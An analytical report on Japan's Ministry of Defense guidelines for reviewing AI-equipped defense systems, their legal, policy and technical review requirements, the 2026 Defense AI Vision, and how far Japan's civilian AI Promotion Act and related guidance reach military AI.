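# Japan's defense AI guidelines and its civilian AI governance

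## The defense guidelines and the civilian rules around them

Japan governs artificial intelligence through two groups of documents. The Ministry of Defense wrote the first for its own work. The main text in that group is the ministry's June 2025 guidelines for research and development of AI-equipped defense systems. Parliament, the Cabinet and the civilian ministries wrote the second group, which consists of a general AI law, a government-wide plan and several layers of voluntary guidance.

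Project managers in the ministry and companies that hope to supply the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's military) have to know which of these apply to a particular system. Suppose a firm has trained an image-recognition model for warehouse robots and now wants to fit it to an unmanned ground vehicle for the military. The firm may already follow one of the voluntary codes for its civilian customers. It needs to find out whether that code or the AI law still matters when the customer is the military, and what else the ministry will ask for.

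The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a government body for AI safety evaluation, issued *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* on 31 March 2026. It is the nearest thing to an official inventory of Japan's AI governance documents. It lists the defense guidelines between a handbook on AI for local governments and a draft guide to civil liability, but its entry for them does not explain how they relate to the civilian documents on the list.

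### Basic terms

A statute is a law that parliament passes, and it can create duties for people who never agreed to them. Voluntary guidance, which lawyers often call soft law, creates no such duties. A ministry or an international body publishes its view of good practice, and organizations decide whether to follow it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a statute may lack penalties, as Japan's AI law does, and guidance can have consequences when its author is also the customer. The Ministry of Defense decides which equipment projects go ahead, so a supplier can hardly treat the ministry's guidelines as optional, even though they carry no penalties of their own.

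International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. It also requires precautions to limit that harm and prohibits weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. Japan states that these principles apply to all weapons, including those that use AI. There is no doubt that they cover military AI, though there may be doubt about how far the civilian AI rules do.

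States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), but the term roughly refers to weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operating them. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms, and in 2019 an expert group under the treaty adopted eleven guiding principles. According to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026), states failed to agree even to open negotiations on binding rules, and work on a text will run until 2028. Japan opposes lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement, but it does not oppose all autonomy in weapons. The Ministry of Defense expects systems that keep humans involved to reduce both human error and labor.

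Much AI is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. The uses the ministry has in mind include translation, forecasting demand for spare parts and sorting satellite images, all of which have close commercial equivalents. A supplier may therefore have to check one product against both the defense guidelines and the civilian rules.

### What the Ministry of Defense has issued

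The *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, sets out how the people who plan and run equipment projects should manage the risks of AI. The guidelines apply from the concept of a project to the end of research and development, and mainly to prototypes. They define AI as machine learning, meaning software that learns its rules from data, and exclude systems that run only on rules engineers wrote by hand. The ministry says that implementers "should comply with" the guidelines. Systems whose AI output affects a destructive function must also pass a legal and policy review before the project starts, and the ministry cancels those that fail.

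The Defense Ministry wrote the guidelines and is responsible for their content, and only its name appears on the cover. The Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (ATLA), the part of the ministry that develops and buys equipment, publishes the guidelines on its website and applies them to projects. Ministry officials also do the screening, which is why The Japan Times described objectivity and reliability as a key challenge.

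Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced the guidelines on 6 June 2025. According to the transcript published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), he gave two reasons for them. They would manage risk across all of the ministry's research and development programs, and they would give predictability to businesses that want to take part, which he expected to bring more AI into equipment. The ministry thus presented the guidelines as a way to speed adoption as well as restrain it, against a background of new ways of warfare and a rapidly declining population. The second reason is the practical one for suppliers, because the guidelines show them in advance what reviewers will ask. But as The Japan Times noted, how well the guidelines work will depend on how willing companies are to disclose AI data that touches on their intellectual property.

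The Japanese Ministry of Defense's slide deck *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) gives four examples of the ministry's work on AI-equipped systems: an unmanned surface vessel for combat support (fiscal years 2024 to 2030), a long-endurance underwater vehicle (2019 to 2024), a system of unmanned ground vehicles (2025 to 2027) and AI for unmanned aircraft (2022 to 2027). These are better read as illustrations than as a list of projects under review, because the underwater project's dates end before the guidelines appeared. The ministry decides case by case how far to apply the new requirements to work that was already under way in June 2025.

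The guidelines grew out of the much broader 2024 Basic Policy, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), which Japan's Ministry of Defense issued that July as its first general policy on AI. The policy's official English title is the MOD Artificial Intelligence Strategy, but it appears as the "Ministry of Defense Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI" in the translated transcript of Nakatani's announcement.

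In the policy the ministry chose seven fields in which to concentrate its use of AI:

- detecting and identifying targets
- collecting and analyzing information
- command and control
- logistics
- unmanned systems
- cybersecurity
- office work

The list is not exclusive, and the ministry encouraged its staff to try AI elsewhere. It reasoned that current AI cannot work out what the problem is, so people must first identify a specific problem and only then ask whether AI would help. Suitable tasks have an identifiable correct answer and usually enough good data for AI to learn from. In all seven fields, AI's role is to support human judgment, and the ministry must keep humans involved when it uses AI.

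In its 2024 Basic Policy, the ministry made a more specific promise for equipment. It would turn Japan's commitments on military AI into its own guidelines for research and development, with the civilian AI Guidelines for Business as one reference among others. Japan had already declared that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement. In November 2023 it had also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement led by the United States. The ministry fulfilled its promise with the June 2025 guidelines.

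On 27 November 2026 the ministry released its Defense AI Vision. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) described it as a revision of the 2024 Basic Policy with stronger language on human command.

### What the civilian side has issued

The AI Promotion Act, Act No. 53 of 2025, is Japan's general law on AI research, development and use. In a one-page outline from the Prime Minister's Office, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, the government justified the law by saying that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many of its people felt uneasy about the technology. Most of the Act is directed at the state. One Asia Lawyers, in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), found that only one of the Act's 28 articles places real duties on companies and that none carries a penalty.

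The Act also requires two further documents. The first, under Article 18, is an AI Basic Plan, which sets policy for the whole government. The Cabinet adopted a plan on 23 December 2025, replaced it with a second on 14 July 2026, and intends to revise it every year for the time being. The second document, under Article 13, is a guideline on appropriate AI development and use. The AI Strategy Headquarters, a body of all Cabinet ministers under the prime minister, adopted it on 19 December 2025. The guideline is non-binding and addresses everyone from research institutes and companies to ordinary citizens.

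The AI Guidelines for Business are older than the Act. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued them in April 2024 as voluntary guidance for organizations, including public bodies, that develop AI, provide it or use it in their business. The current version, 1.2, is dated 31 March 2026, as is its annex, which is summarized in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2026). J-AISI's catalogue refers to version 1.1 because the institute issued it on the day version 1.2 came out. The ministries updated the guidelines mainly because of the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and of "physical AI" in robots and other machines, as they explained in *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). The military is also interested in both. The Ministry of Defense sent its cyber division as an observer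 to the joint meeting of two advisory councils on 12 March 2026, according to the minutes, MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026).

At the international level, the G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. The process produced guiding principles, first for developers of advanced AI systems and then for everyone involved with such systems, and a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

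J-AISI is an institution that the government founded in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* (Kiuchi, 2025), a presentation by the minister then in charge of science policy, describes its mission as research and standards on safety evaluation, and cooperation with its foreign counterparts. J-AISI's publications are reference guides.

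| Document or body | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima AI Process principles and code of conduct | G7 | 2023 | Developers of advanced AI; the later principles cover all AI actors | Voluntary |
| J-AISI | Japanese government | February 2024 | Developers and providers, through its guides | Reference guides only |
| AI Guidelines for Business | MIC and METI | April 2024; version 1.2, 31 March 2026 | AI developers, providers and business users | Voluntary |
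| 2024 Basic Policy | Ministry of Defense | July 2024; revised November 2026 | The ministry and the Self-Defense Forces | Internal policy |
| AI Promotion Act | Parliament | Passed 28 May 2025; fully in force 1 September 2025 | Mainly the state; also local governments, research bodies, businesses and the public | Statute without penalties |
| Defense guidelines, version 1 | Ministry of Defense; ATLA publishes them | 6 June 2025 | People who plan and run equipment research and development | Ministry guidance that implementers "should comply with" |
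| Article 13 guideline | AI Strategy Headquarters | 19 December 2025 | Everyone who develops or uses AI | Not binding |
| AI Basic Plan | Cabinet | 23 December 2025; second plan, 14 July 2026 | The government | Cabinet decision under the Act |
| Defense AI Vision | Ministry of Defense | 27 November 2026 | The ministry and the Self-Defense Forces | Internal policy |

### The order of events

Japan had civilian AI guidance before it had an AI law. By July 2024 the Hiroshima AI Process, J-AISI and the AI Guidelines for Business all existed, and the Ministry of Defense referred to each of them in the 2024 Basic Policy. On 4 February 2025 a government study group recommended a statutory basis for official guidance and fact-finding. The Cabinet approved a bill on 28 February, and Parliament passed it on 28 May. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, two days before Nakatani announced the defense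 guidelines.

It would be easy to take the two for a single package, but I see little to support that reading beyond the dates.

Nakatani traced the guidelines to the 2024 Basic Policy. The guidelines' background chapter covers American, French and British policy on military AI, the Political Declaration and the talks on LAWS, but does not mention the Act. There was not yet much in the civilian system to refer to, because the provisions on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters took effect only on 1 September 2025, and the Article 13 guideline followed in December.

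The Defense AI Vision came after all of these, and in it the ministry committed to taking account of the AI Basic Plan, 日本時事新聞 reported. The defense guidelines do not appear to have been updated to reflect these changes. J-AISI's March 2026 catalogue still linked to version 1, which takes its definition of AI from the 2024 Basic Policy that the ministry has since revised. The ministry calls the guidelines a living document and has promised to update them as appropriate.

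## How a defense AI project is reviewed

A project to build an AI-equipped system starts with classification. Depending on the result, either the project goes through two reviews, one of law and policy and one of technology, or the office running it checks its own work.

### Classification

A system is low-risk if the output of its AI does not affect a function with destructive capability. If the output does affect such a function, the system goes to the legal and policy review and is classed as "high-risk" only if it passes. The ministry has therefore already judged every high-risk system to be acceptable in law and policy.

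The guidelines use "risk" in a narrow sense. Japan's Ministry of Defense distinguished high-risk from low-risk systems with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in mind. A system that might leak personal data or give analysts a false picture of a border incident would still be low-risk if no destructive function depended on its output.

Software that aims a gun is easy to classify. A program that ranks possible targets for an officer, who then orders a strike from a different platform, is harder to classify because a person stands between the output and the weapon, and the weapon may belong to another system. The ministry does not define "affect" in the text, and its two language versions differ slightly. The Japanese original refers to destructive functions within "the system", while the provisional English translation refers to "the system in which the equipment is included". Under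 the English wording, officials would have to consider the larger system that the equipment joins. A company that supplies target-recognition software should probably prepare for the full review.

### The legal and policy review

This review takes place before the project starts, while the equipment is still a concept. The body that makes the ministry's overall decisions on AI-equipped systems examines the office that will run the project, and its reviewers include legal experts. If they find the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it. The guidelines provide no way to appeal or to resubmit a revised concept.

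Reviewers apply Requirement A, which has a legal part, A-1, and a policy part, A-2. For A-1, they check the concept against the main rules of international humanitarian law: distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding excessive civilian harm, taking precautions and not causing unnecessary suffering. They expect precautions at every stage, from choosing a target to the attack itself. They also check whether the Self-Defense Forces could use the equipment without breaking any other applicable international or domestic law.

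The ministry acknowledges that none of this is particular to AI. Japan's position is that it will not develop any equipment whose use would be illegal. The ministry listed A-1 anyway because so much of the debate about new weapons concerns compliance with the law. For suppliers, A-1 adds a review step that applies existing rules.

A-2 excludes lethal autonomous weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". Reviewers ask whether the concept allows "an appropriate level of human judgment" and keeps the weapon within a responsible chain of human command. The ministry does not say what level is appropriate, and A-2 does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that picks its own targets within an area and period that a commander has set could therefore pass or fail, depending on how reviewers read "appropriate".

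The policy behind A-2 comes from a working paper that Japan submitted in May 2024, after the UN asked its members for their views on LAWS. In it, Japan argued that no state should develop or use the weapons that A-2 now excludes, or any weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Japan also said that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Japan wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

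Because A-2 is policy, not law, the ministry will consider revising it if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should follow. The November 2026 talks on LAWS left open whether the text due by 2028 will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The participating states did endorse elements for the text, including suitable limits on the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation. If Japan added these to A-2, reviewers would have a firmer standard to apply than "appropriate".

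### The technical review

In the technical review, officials check whether the prototype matches the approved concept. They assess whether it has the functions it needs to keep meeting Requirement A in service, and whether the project has done enough to reduce its risks. A panel of ministry staff with specialist knowledge of AI examines the project office and consults outside experts "as necessary".

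The ministry gives four examples of milestones for this review: before the project starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation. A project could have others.

The panel applies the seven parts of Requirement B. In an appendix, the ministry suggests tools from the US Department of Defense's Responsible AI Toolkit for checking some of these parts. Most of the tools are open source, and the ministry presents them as reference information only.

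| Requirement | What reviewers look for | Examples of suggested tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B-1 Human responsibility | The operator can intervene at the right time and to the right degree; the operator's role and responsibility are clear | None |
| B-2 Operator understanding | Operators can learn how the system behaves; the design guards against over-reliance and lets operators correct faults | A nine-question survey of trust in a system; drift detection, which shows when real data no longer resemble the training data |
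| B-3 Fairness | The project sets fairness requirements for its data and keeps bias at an acceptable level | FairML; What-If Tool |
| B-4 Verifiability and transparency | The project records its methods, data and algorithms for later checks, and names an accountable person | Data cards and model cards (standard descriptions of a dataset or model) |
| B-5 Reliability and validity | Testing uses varied measures; the project considers realistic data and security; the AI does not make connected equipment less reliable | Estimates of a model's uncertainty; simulated attacks on the model |
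| B-6 Safety | A safety mechanism reduces the risk of malfunction or serious accident | PyOD, which detects anomalies in data |
| B-7 Compliance with law | The project has considered how to keep operation within international law, domestic law and internal rules | None |

The ministry suggests no tools for B-1 and B-7, the parts closest to Requirement A, so the panel must judge for itself whether an operator has enough control and whether a system will stay within the law. Even where tools exist, the ministry sets no pass marks. It does not say how much bias is acceptable, and for security it asks only whether the project has considered protective measures. Some of the tools are also poorly suited to weapons. FairML, for instance, tests whether a model's predictions depend on attributes such as race or gender, which could matter for a system that classifies people but is of little use for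 one that tells ships apart.

For low-risk systems, the project office goes through the same seven items itself at ordinary progress meetings. No one reviews the project against Requirement A, although the office must still consider lawful operation under B-7.

### Where the requirements come from

The guidelines draw mostly on foreign and international sources. The most important is the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by December 2024. Many of its ten measures have counterparts in the Japanese requirements. Endorsing states should conduct legal reviews, reduce unintended bias, keep development auditable, train personnel not to trust AI too readily, and test systems throughout their life cycles. The Declaration is more demanding than the guidelines in at least one respect. Its examples of suitable safeguards include the ability to disengage or deactivate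 a system that behaves in unintended ways, whereas B-6 calls only for "a safety mechanism".

The ministry also cites the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI from 2020 and its 2022 strategy for implementing them, a 2021 opinion by France's military ethics committee on autonomy in lethal weapons, and the United Kingdom's 2022 policy on AI in defense. It compares Requirement B with other countries' military AI principles to show that the two are consistent.

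The defense guidelines cite no Japanese civilian framework, and their Japanese text does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the AI Guidelines for Business or J-AISI. They have an indirect link to civilian governance through the 2024 Basic Policy, in which the ministry took ideas such as human-centeredness, safety and fairness from the AI Guidelines for Business. But the defense guidelines do not give suppliers credit for following a civilian code, so a company would still have to show the panel how its system meets each part of Requirement B.

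### Two illustrations

The classifications below are illustrations, not decisions by the ministry.

The first concerns the combat-support unmanned surface vessel, which the ministry's overview slides list without giving its class. If the AI only steers the vessel and avoids collisions, while people control any weapons separately, the project office could argue that the system is low-risk. A strict official might reply that steering determines what a weapon on board can reach.

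Now suppose the AI identifies hostile ships and passes their positions to a weapon. Its output then clearly affects a destructive function, so the concept needs a legal and policy review. Under A-1, reviewers would ask how the vessel distinguishes a naval supply ship from a fishing boat. Under A-2, they would probably ask what it does when it loses contact with its operators. A vessel that holds fire until contact returns would be much easier to approve than one that keeps attacking without it. The technical panel would later check that the prototype behaves this way and that its test data include crowded shipping lanes as well as open sea.

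The actual project cannot follow this order because it was already under way when the guidelines appeared. The ministry handles such projects individually. It is too late to review the project before it starts, but it lasts until 2030 and may still have design approval, testing or operation ahead of it. The ministry does not say in the guidelines whether it would cancel a running project that failed Requirement A.

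The second example is a tool that forecasts which spare parts each base will need. The guidelines may not cover it, since they mainly apply to prototypes of defense equipment and the ministry might buy the tool as ordinary software. If the ministry developed a machine-learning tool like this as prototype equipment, it would be low-risk, because its output leads to purchase orders and not to the use of a weapon.

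The project office would then assess the tool itself, and its main concern should be the data. A model trained on peacetime consumption may badly underestimate what units need in a conflict, so the office would want to test it on simulated wartime demand under B-5. The tool would also need some protection against over-reliance under B-2, such as a way for supply officers to question a surprising forecast. Forecasting ammunition instead of spare parts would probably not change the class, since the number of shells in a depot does not affect how a gun works, though the wording leaves some room for doubt.

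### Where the review can fail

Classification matters most, because a low-risk label exempts a project from both reviews. Yet the guidelines do not specify who assigns the label. If the project office does, it has an obvious incentive to classify its own project as low-risk.

The overview slides support The Japan Times's concern about objectivity, since they show officials on both sides of each review and outsiders only as advisers to the technical panel. As a safeguard, the ministry separates the reviewers from the project office and includes legal experts in the first review. This should help catch problems that a project team overlooks, but it does much less to counter interests that the whole ministry shares, such as getting unmanned systems into service. The guidelines also do not commit the ministry to publishing review results, so outsiders would have difficulty judging how strict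 the reviews are.

Outside technical experts could provide some of the independence the review lacks, but the ministry lets the panel decide whether to consult them. It accepts that a review may require advanced knowledge of AI safety and quality control. In the Japanese appendix, it also recommends hearing from people who know about past failures of AI systems.

Another weakness is that the review depends on suppliers. B-4 requires a project to account for the data and algorithms behind its AI, which a company may regard as trade secrets. The guidelines do not cover what happens if the company refuses to disclose them. The panel could presumably withhold approval at the next milestone, but that would delay equipment the ministry wants. B-4 also requires the project to name a person responsible for accountability within the development organization, which includes its contractors. The panel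 could question that person but might not get the data.

The ministry left the detailed review procedures and institutional arrangements to separate rules. The guidelines do not specify what documents a supplier must submit or how reviewers settle disagreements. The ministry argues in general terms that projects vary and AI changes quickly, so fixed procedures may not remain appropriate. That is reasonable, but it makes reviews less predictable for businesses, and predictability was one of the two reasons for issuing the guidelines.

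### Operation and the Defense AI Vision

The last milestone the ministry names comes just before operation. The guidelines recommend that military units try out prototypes and take over risk management once they can handle it, but contain no procedure for the units to follow after that.

An AI system can change in service, especially if someone retrains it on new data. The Japanese appendix refers to a review question about the effects of retraining during operation, but no such question appears in the list of criteria. The English translation of the appendix is worded differently and does not mention retraining. The reference may be left over from an earlier draft.

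The Defense AI Vision of November 2026 covers operation as well as research. According to 日本時事新聞, it has five principles:

1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility.
2. Use is responsible and follows law and rules.
3. AI is safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. The ministry can keep using the technology and data it needs, on its own terms.
5. Adoption starts from the mission, and both adoption and improvement are quick.

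The third principle does the most to fill the gap. The ministry assumes that an AI system's performance can change after it enters service, so it calls for monitoring during operation, periodic re-evaluation, checks with each update, and rollback to an earlier version if necessary. It also wants people to be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a decision, as far as is technically possible and reasonable. For the unmanned vessel, a new version of its recognition software would need checking even though the original passed every review.

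The Straits Times contrasted the 2024 wording on human control, "human involvement must be ensured", with the new statement that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The ministry also wants people to move from merely checking the AI's output to setting its purpose and authority, supervising it according to its use and risk, and intervening when needed. This might give commanders better control of a complex system, but it might also mean that nobody looks at many of the individual outputs. The ministry plans to train users and supervisors to compare AI proposals with other information, so that they are less likely to trust the AI uncritically.

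The Vision also covers systems that the guidelines may not. It lists demand forecasting for supplies as a use of AI, so its principles would apply to the spare-parts tool even if the ministry bought it off the shelf. To avoid depending on one company, the ministry intends to check whether it can take its data and specifications to another supplier when a contract ends. Contracts written with this in mind could also make it easier for reviewers to obtain information.

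So far the Vision sets out principles and directions, with no budget or timetable. 日本時事新聞 noted that it does not specify which missions need human supervision, or at what stage. An implementation plan is to follow, with a responsible person, a schedule and measures of success for each priority project. Until the plan is published, suppliers can expect the ministry to want monitoring and rollback, but they cannot tell how often a system will need re-evaluation or who will do it.

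## Whether the AI Promotion Act and the AI Safety Institute cover defense

The full text of the AI Promotion Act neither mentions nor exempts defense, weapons or the Self-Defense Forces, in its articles or its supplementary provisions (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, 2025). Military AI therefore falls within the Act, whether or not the defense ministry's own guidelines mention it. This changes little for a particular project, because the Act consists mostly of instructions to the government.

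### The scope of the Act

Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve citizens' lives and develop the national economy. Parliament has included security in the purpose clauses of other laws. The Basic Act on Cybersecurity, for example, includes contributing to Japan's national security among its aims. The Cabinet Office officials who drafted the AI bill quoted that clause in a January 2025 briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills, but left security out of Article 1. That omission is a natural starting point for an argument that the Act is purely civilian.

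That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3, whose second paragraph calls AI important "from the perspective of national security" as well as for the economy. In their briefing, the drafters described AI as a dual-use technology, like rockets or satellite positioning but with a much wider range of uses. They also gave security as one reason Japan needed a new law, since the existing basic laws on science and on the digital society had no provisions on security. The briefing accompanied a draft and is not binding, but the draft's security wording is the same as the final Act's. The government's one-page outline of the law also puts security next to the economy.

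Still, Article 3(2) is mostly about industrial capacity. It commits Japan to keeping its own ability to research and develop AI and to making its AI industry more competitive. It does not call for AI weapons or set any conditions on them.

Article 2 of the Act defines AI by its function, as technology that replaces human cognition, inference and judgment by artificial means, along with the information systems that use it. The definition does not depend on who uses the technology or why, so it covers a model that identifies hostile ships as well as one that reads X-rays. The drafters mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, not AI for a single task, but the text does not limit the definition to it. The definition also seems broader than the one in the defense guidelines, which cover only machine learning. A targeting aid that ran entirely on hand-written rules would fall outside the defense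 review but could still count as AI under the Act.

A military use of AI that complied with other laws would probably not count as a wrongful purpose under Article 3(4). The provision warns that developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or by improper methods may contribute to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and it requires countermeasures such as transparency. The drafters' examples were all civilian, such as training a model to write malware or cloning someone's voice for fraud.

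Under Article 3(5), AI research and use should contribute to the peace and development of Japan and the international community. I doubt that citing this provision would help opponents of military AI much. The drafters explained it as being about international cooperation, with the Hiroshima AI Process as their example, and a defense ministry can describe deterrence as a contribution to peace.

### What coverage means in practice

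The provisions that could matter to a defense project are these:

| Provision | Content | Consequence for defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 4 | The state plans and carries out AI promotion, and uses AI actively in its administrative work | The Ministry of Defense is part of the state, though "administrative affairs" fits its office work better than combat |
| Article 6 | Research bodies should try to develop AI and cooperate with the state; the state must respect university researchers' independence | A university could cite the second part if officials pressed it to join a defense project |
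| Article 7 | Businesses must cooperate with the state's AI measures | A duty without a penalty |
| Article 12 | The state promotes shared computing facilities and datasets | Defense suppliers are not excluded from using them |
| Article 13 | The state prepares guidelines in line with international norms | The resulting guideline addresses all ministries |
| Article 16 | The state studies AI trends and cases of harm, then gives guidance and advice | Suppliers could receive advice, but need no approval |
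| Article 18 | The Cabinet adopts an AI Basic Plan | The plan addresses the whole government |
| Articles 24 and 25 | Every minister sits on the AI Strategy Headquarters, which can ask ministries for material and explanations | The defense minister is a member, and the headquarters can ask about military AI |
| Supplementary Article 2 | The government reviews how the Act is working and takes any measures it finds necessary | A possible route to stricter rules |

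The Act requires no license, report or test from the firm that wants to fit its warehouse vision model to an unmanned ground vehicle. Article 7 does oblige the firm to cooperate with the government's measures for promoting AI, and this duty would seem to cover a defense research program if the government counted one among those measures. But the Act gives officials no power to order a company to take part or to punish one that declines. The drafters justified the duty by the role companies play in bringing research into everyday use and did not mention defense needs. A contract with ATLA would impose much stricter obligations on the firm.

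Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to an investigation power, and it is poorly suited to military AI. Officials are to analyze cases in which improper AI development or use infringed the rights and interests of "the citizens". That wording might cover a badly designed prototype that injured bystanders at a test range in Japan, but it would be much harder to apply to a strike that killed civilians abroad. The main rules for such a strike are in international humanitarian law, which applies regardless of the Act.

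The AI Strategy Headquarters has more potential to oversee defense AI. Its power to ask ministries for material has no exception for defense, so it could request an account of how the Ministry of Defense reviews its projects. However, it can only ask, and the Act does not specify what happens if a ministry refuses. The defense minister is a member, but this is weak evidence that the headquarters was meant to supervise weapons, because Article 24 appoints all the ministers. When the drafters listed the bodies whose work the headquarters would span, they named the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy in the Cabinet Secretariat, but not the Ministry of Defense. The list was open-ended, so the omission indicates their priorities but does not exclude the ministry.

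The Act therefore gives defense some support and places few limits on it. Two Communist members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, objected to the bill for roughly this reason.

### The dispute in the Diet

Tetsuya Shiokawa raised the military use of AI in the lower house Cabinet Committee before it approved the bill on 18 April 2025. According to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), he linked the security wording in the bill's principles to a joint project with the United States. In December 2023 the two countries had agreed to research AI for unmanned aircraft that would fly with next-generation fighters. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had since shown a concept for unmanned aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. Shiokawa argued that developing such weapons was unacceptable for a country whose constitution renounces war, and demanded a ban on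 AI in lethal weapons.

Masanori Kegoya, a deputy director general at the Ministry of Defense, replied that the drone's capabilities were still undecided. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, said the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. This did not satisfy Shiokawa, who wanted the government to renounce all military AI.

Satoshi Inoue took up the argument in an upper house committee on 27 May, the day before the bill became law. He asked for the bill to ban military use of AI, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025). As evidence that the military was adopting AI, he cited the Ground Self-Defense Force's first budget for attack drones and a speech in which its chief of staff said that AI and unmanned technology would transform combat. The chief of staff had also spoken of increasing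 lethality. When Inoue asked whether the ministry would allow this, Kegoya answered that greater lethality was one factor in reducing Japanese casualties.

Japan Press Weekly is sympathetic to the Communist Party and gives each official reply in about a sentence, so Kiuchi and Kegoya may have said much more. In the replies it reported, Kegoya defended the military's aims and Kiuchi ruled out one kind of weapon, but neither argued that the bill left the military out. Both sides seem to have assumed that the Act would cover military AI.

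One can argue for a written limit without accepting Shiokawa's total ban. Kiuchi's assurance covered only fully autonomous weapons, so a system with a person nominally in charge would fall outside it. The assurance was also a statement of policy, which a later government could drop without asking parliament. Members had to vote without the defense guidelines, which Defense Minister Nakatani announced nine days after the bill passed. A prohibition in the Act would have bound the ministry even without penalties, and only parliament could have removed it.

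The best argument for the government's position is that "military use" is much too broad a category to ban. It includes translation, forecasting spare-parts needs, defense against cyberattacks, and systems that keep Japanese personnel out of danger. In a working paper for the United Nations dated 11 April 2025, a week before the committee vote, Japan argued that states should weigh the benefits of military AI as well as its risks, and consider security together with humanitarian concerns. The bill's drafters also argued that other countries were racing to develop AI and that Japan had to keep a capability of its own. A ban would have given up that capability in defense while other countries went ahead. International humanitarian law would still apply to any weapon Japan built.

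I find the government's argument persuasive against a total ban but not against a narrower one. The government could have written into the Act Kiuchi's earlier statement to the committee that Japan would not build fully autonomous lethal weapons. The lack of an agreed definition of such weapons among states need not have prevented this, since the Ministry of Defense found workable wording for its own Requirement A-2 within days of the Act's passage. As a result, Japan's refusal to build these weapons rests on ministry policy, which the ministry has said it may revise.

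The committees also attached resolutions to the bill. These make requests of the government but do not change the law. The lower house committee made 15 requests and the upper house committee made 20, and neither resolution mentioned military use. (The lower house text is dated 24 April, although Japan Press Weekly reported that the committee voted on 18 April.) Members asked for action on deepfake pornography, Japanese-language models, support for startups and, in the upper house, data centers and jobs. Both committees made human dignity a basic premise and called for research on AI alignment, which aims to keep AI in line with human ethics, values and purposes.

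Both resolutions ask the government to consider, if new risks emerge that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle, regulation that is stricter where the risk is greater. Of the resolutions' requests, this one has the most potential to affect defense. The committees did not limit it to civilian risks, so a member who wanted statutory limits on military AI could cite it when the government reviews the Act.

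### The Basic Plan and the Article 13 guideline

The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan and the Cabinet adopts it, so the defense minister has a part in both steps. The drafters expected the plan to restate the principles in Article 3, including the one on security. But the Act neither requires the plan to cover defense nor forbids it, so the Cabinet decides each time it revises the plan. In the Defense AI Vision, the Ministry of Defense committed to taking the plan into account.

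The Article 13 guideline, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), is more specific. It names ten elements of appropriate AI, including fairness, safety, transparency and security, but does not mention defense or the military. National security appears only in a list of risks, with cyberattacks as the example.

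The section on government bodies nonetheless reaches the Ministry of Defense. It addresses "the national government" as a whole and has no exception for any ministry. It contains three expectations that matter here:

- Each ministry and agency appoints an AI governance officer.
- Ministries that use AI in administration manage its risks and keep the basis for their decisions as clear as possible.
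- Government bodies that develop and provide AI also follow the section for research institutes and businesses, which covers risk management over the whole life of a system, information for users, and safety.

The third point might apply to a prototype that ATLA develops, but this is uncertain because the guideline refers to "developing and providing" AI, and ATLA develops equipment for the Self-Defense Forces, which belong to the same ministry. In any case, the guideline is voluntary, and the headquarters asks each organization to respond at a level that suits its position and the risks involved.

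Some of the guideline makes little sense for weapons. Under its safety element, the use of AI should not harm human life, body or property, but a missile is designed to cause such harm. The headquarters evidently wrote this element for civilian products. The ministry could apply it to accidents and unintended harm, or to its translation and logistics software, but would have to work out that interpretation itself. The human-centricity element is easier to apply to defense because it leaves the final decision on the scope and conditions of AI use to a human, which is close to what the ministry says about its own systems.

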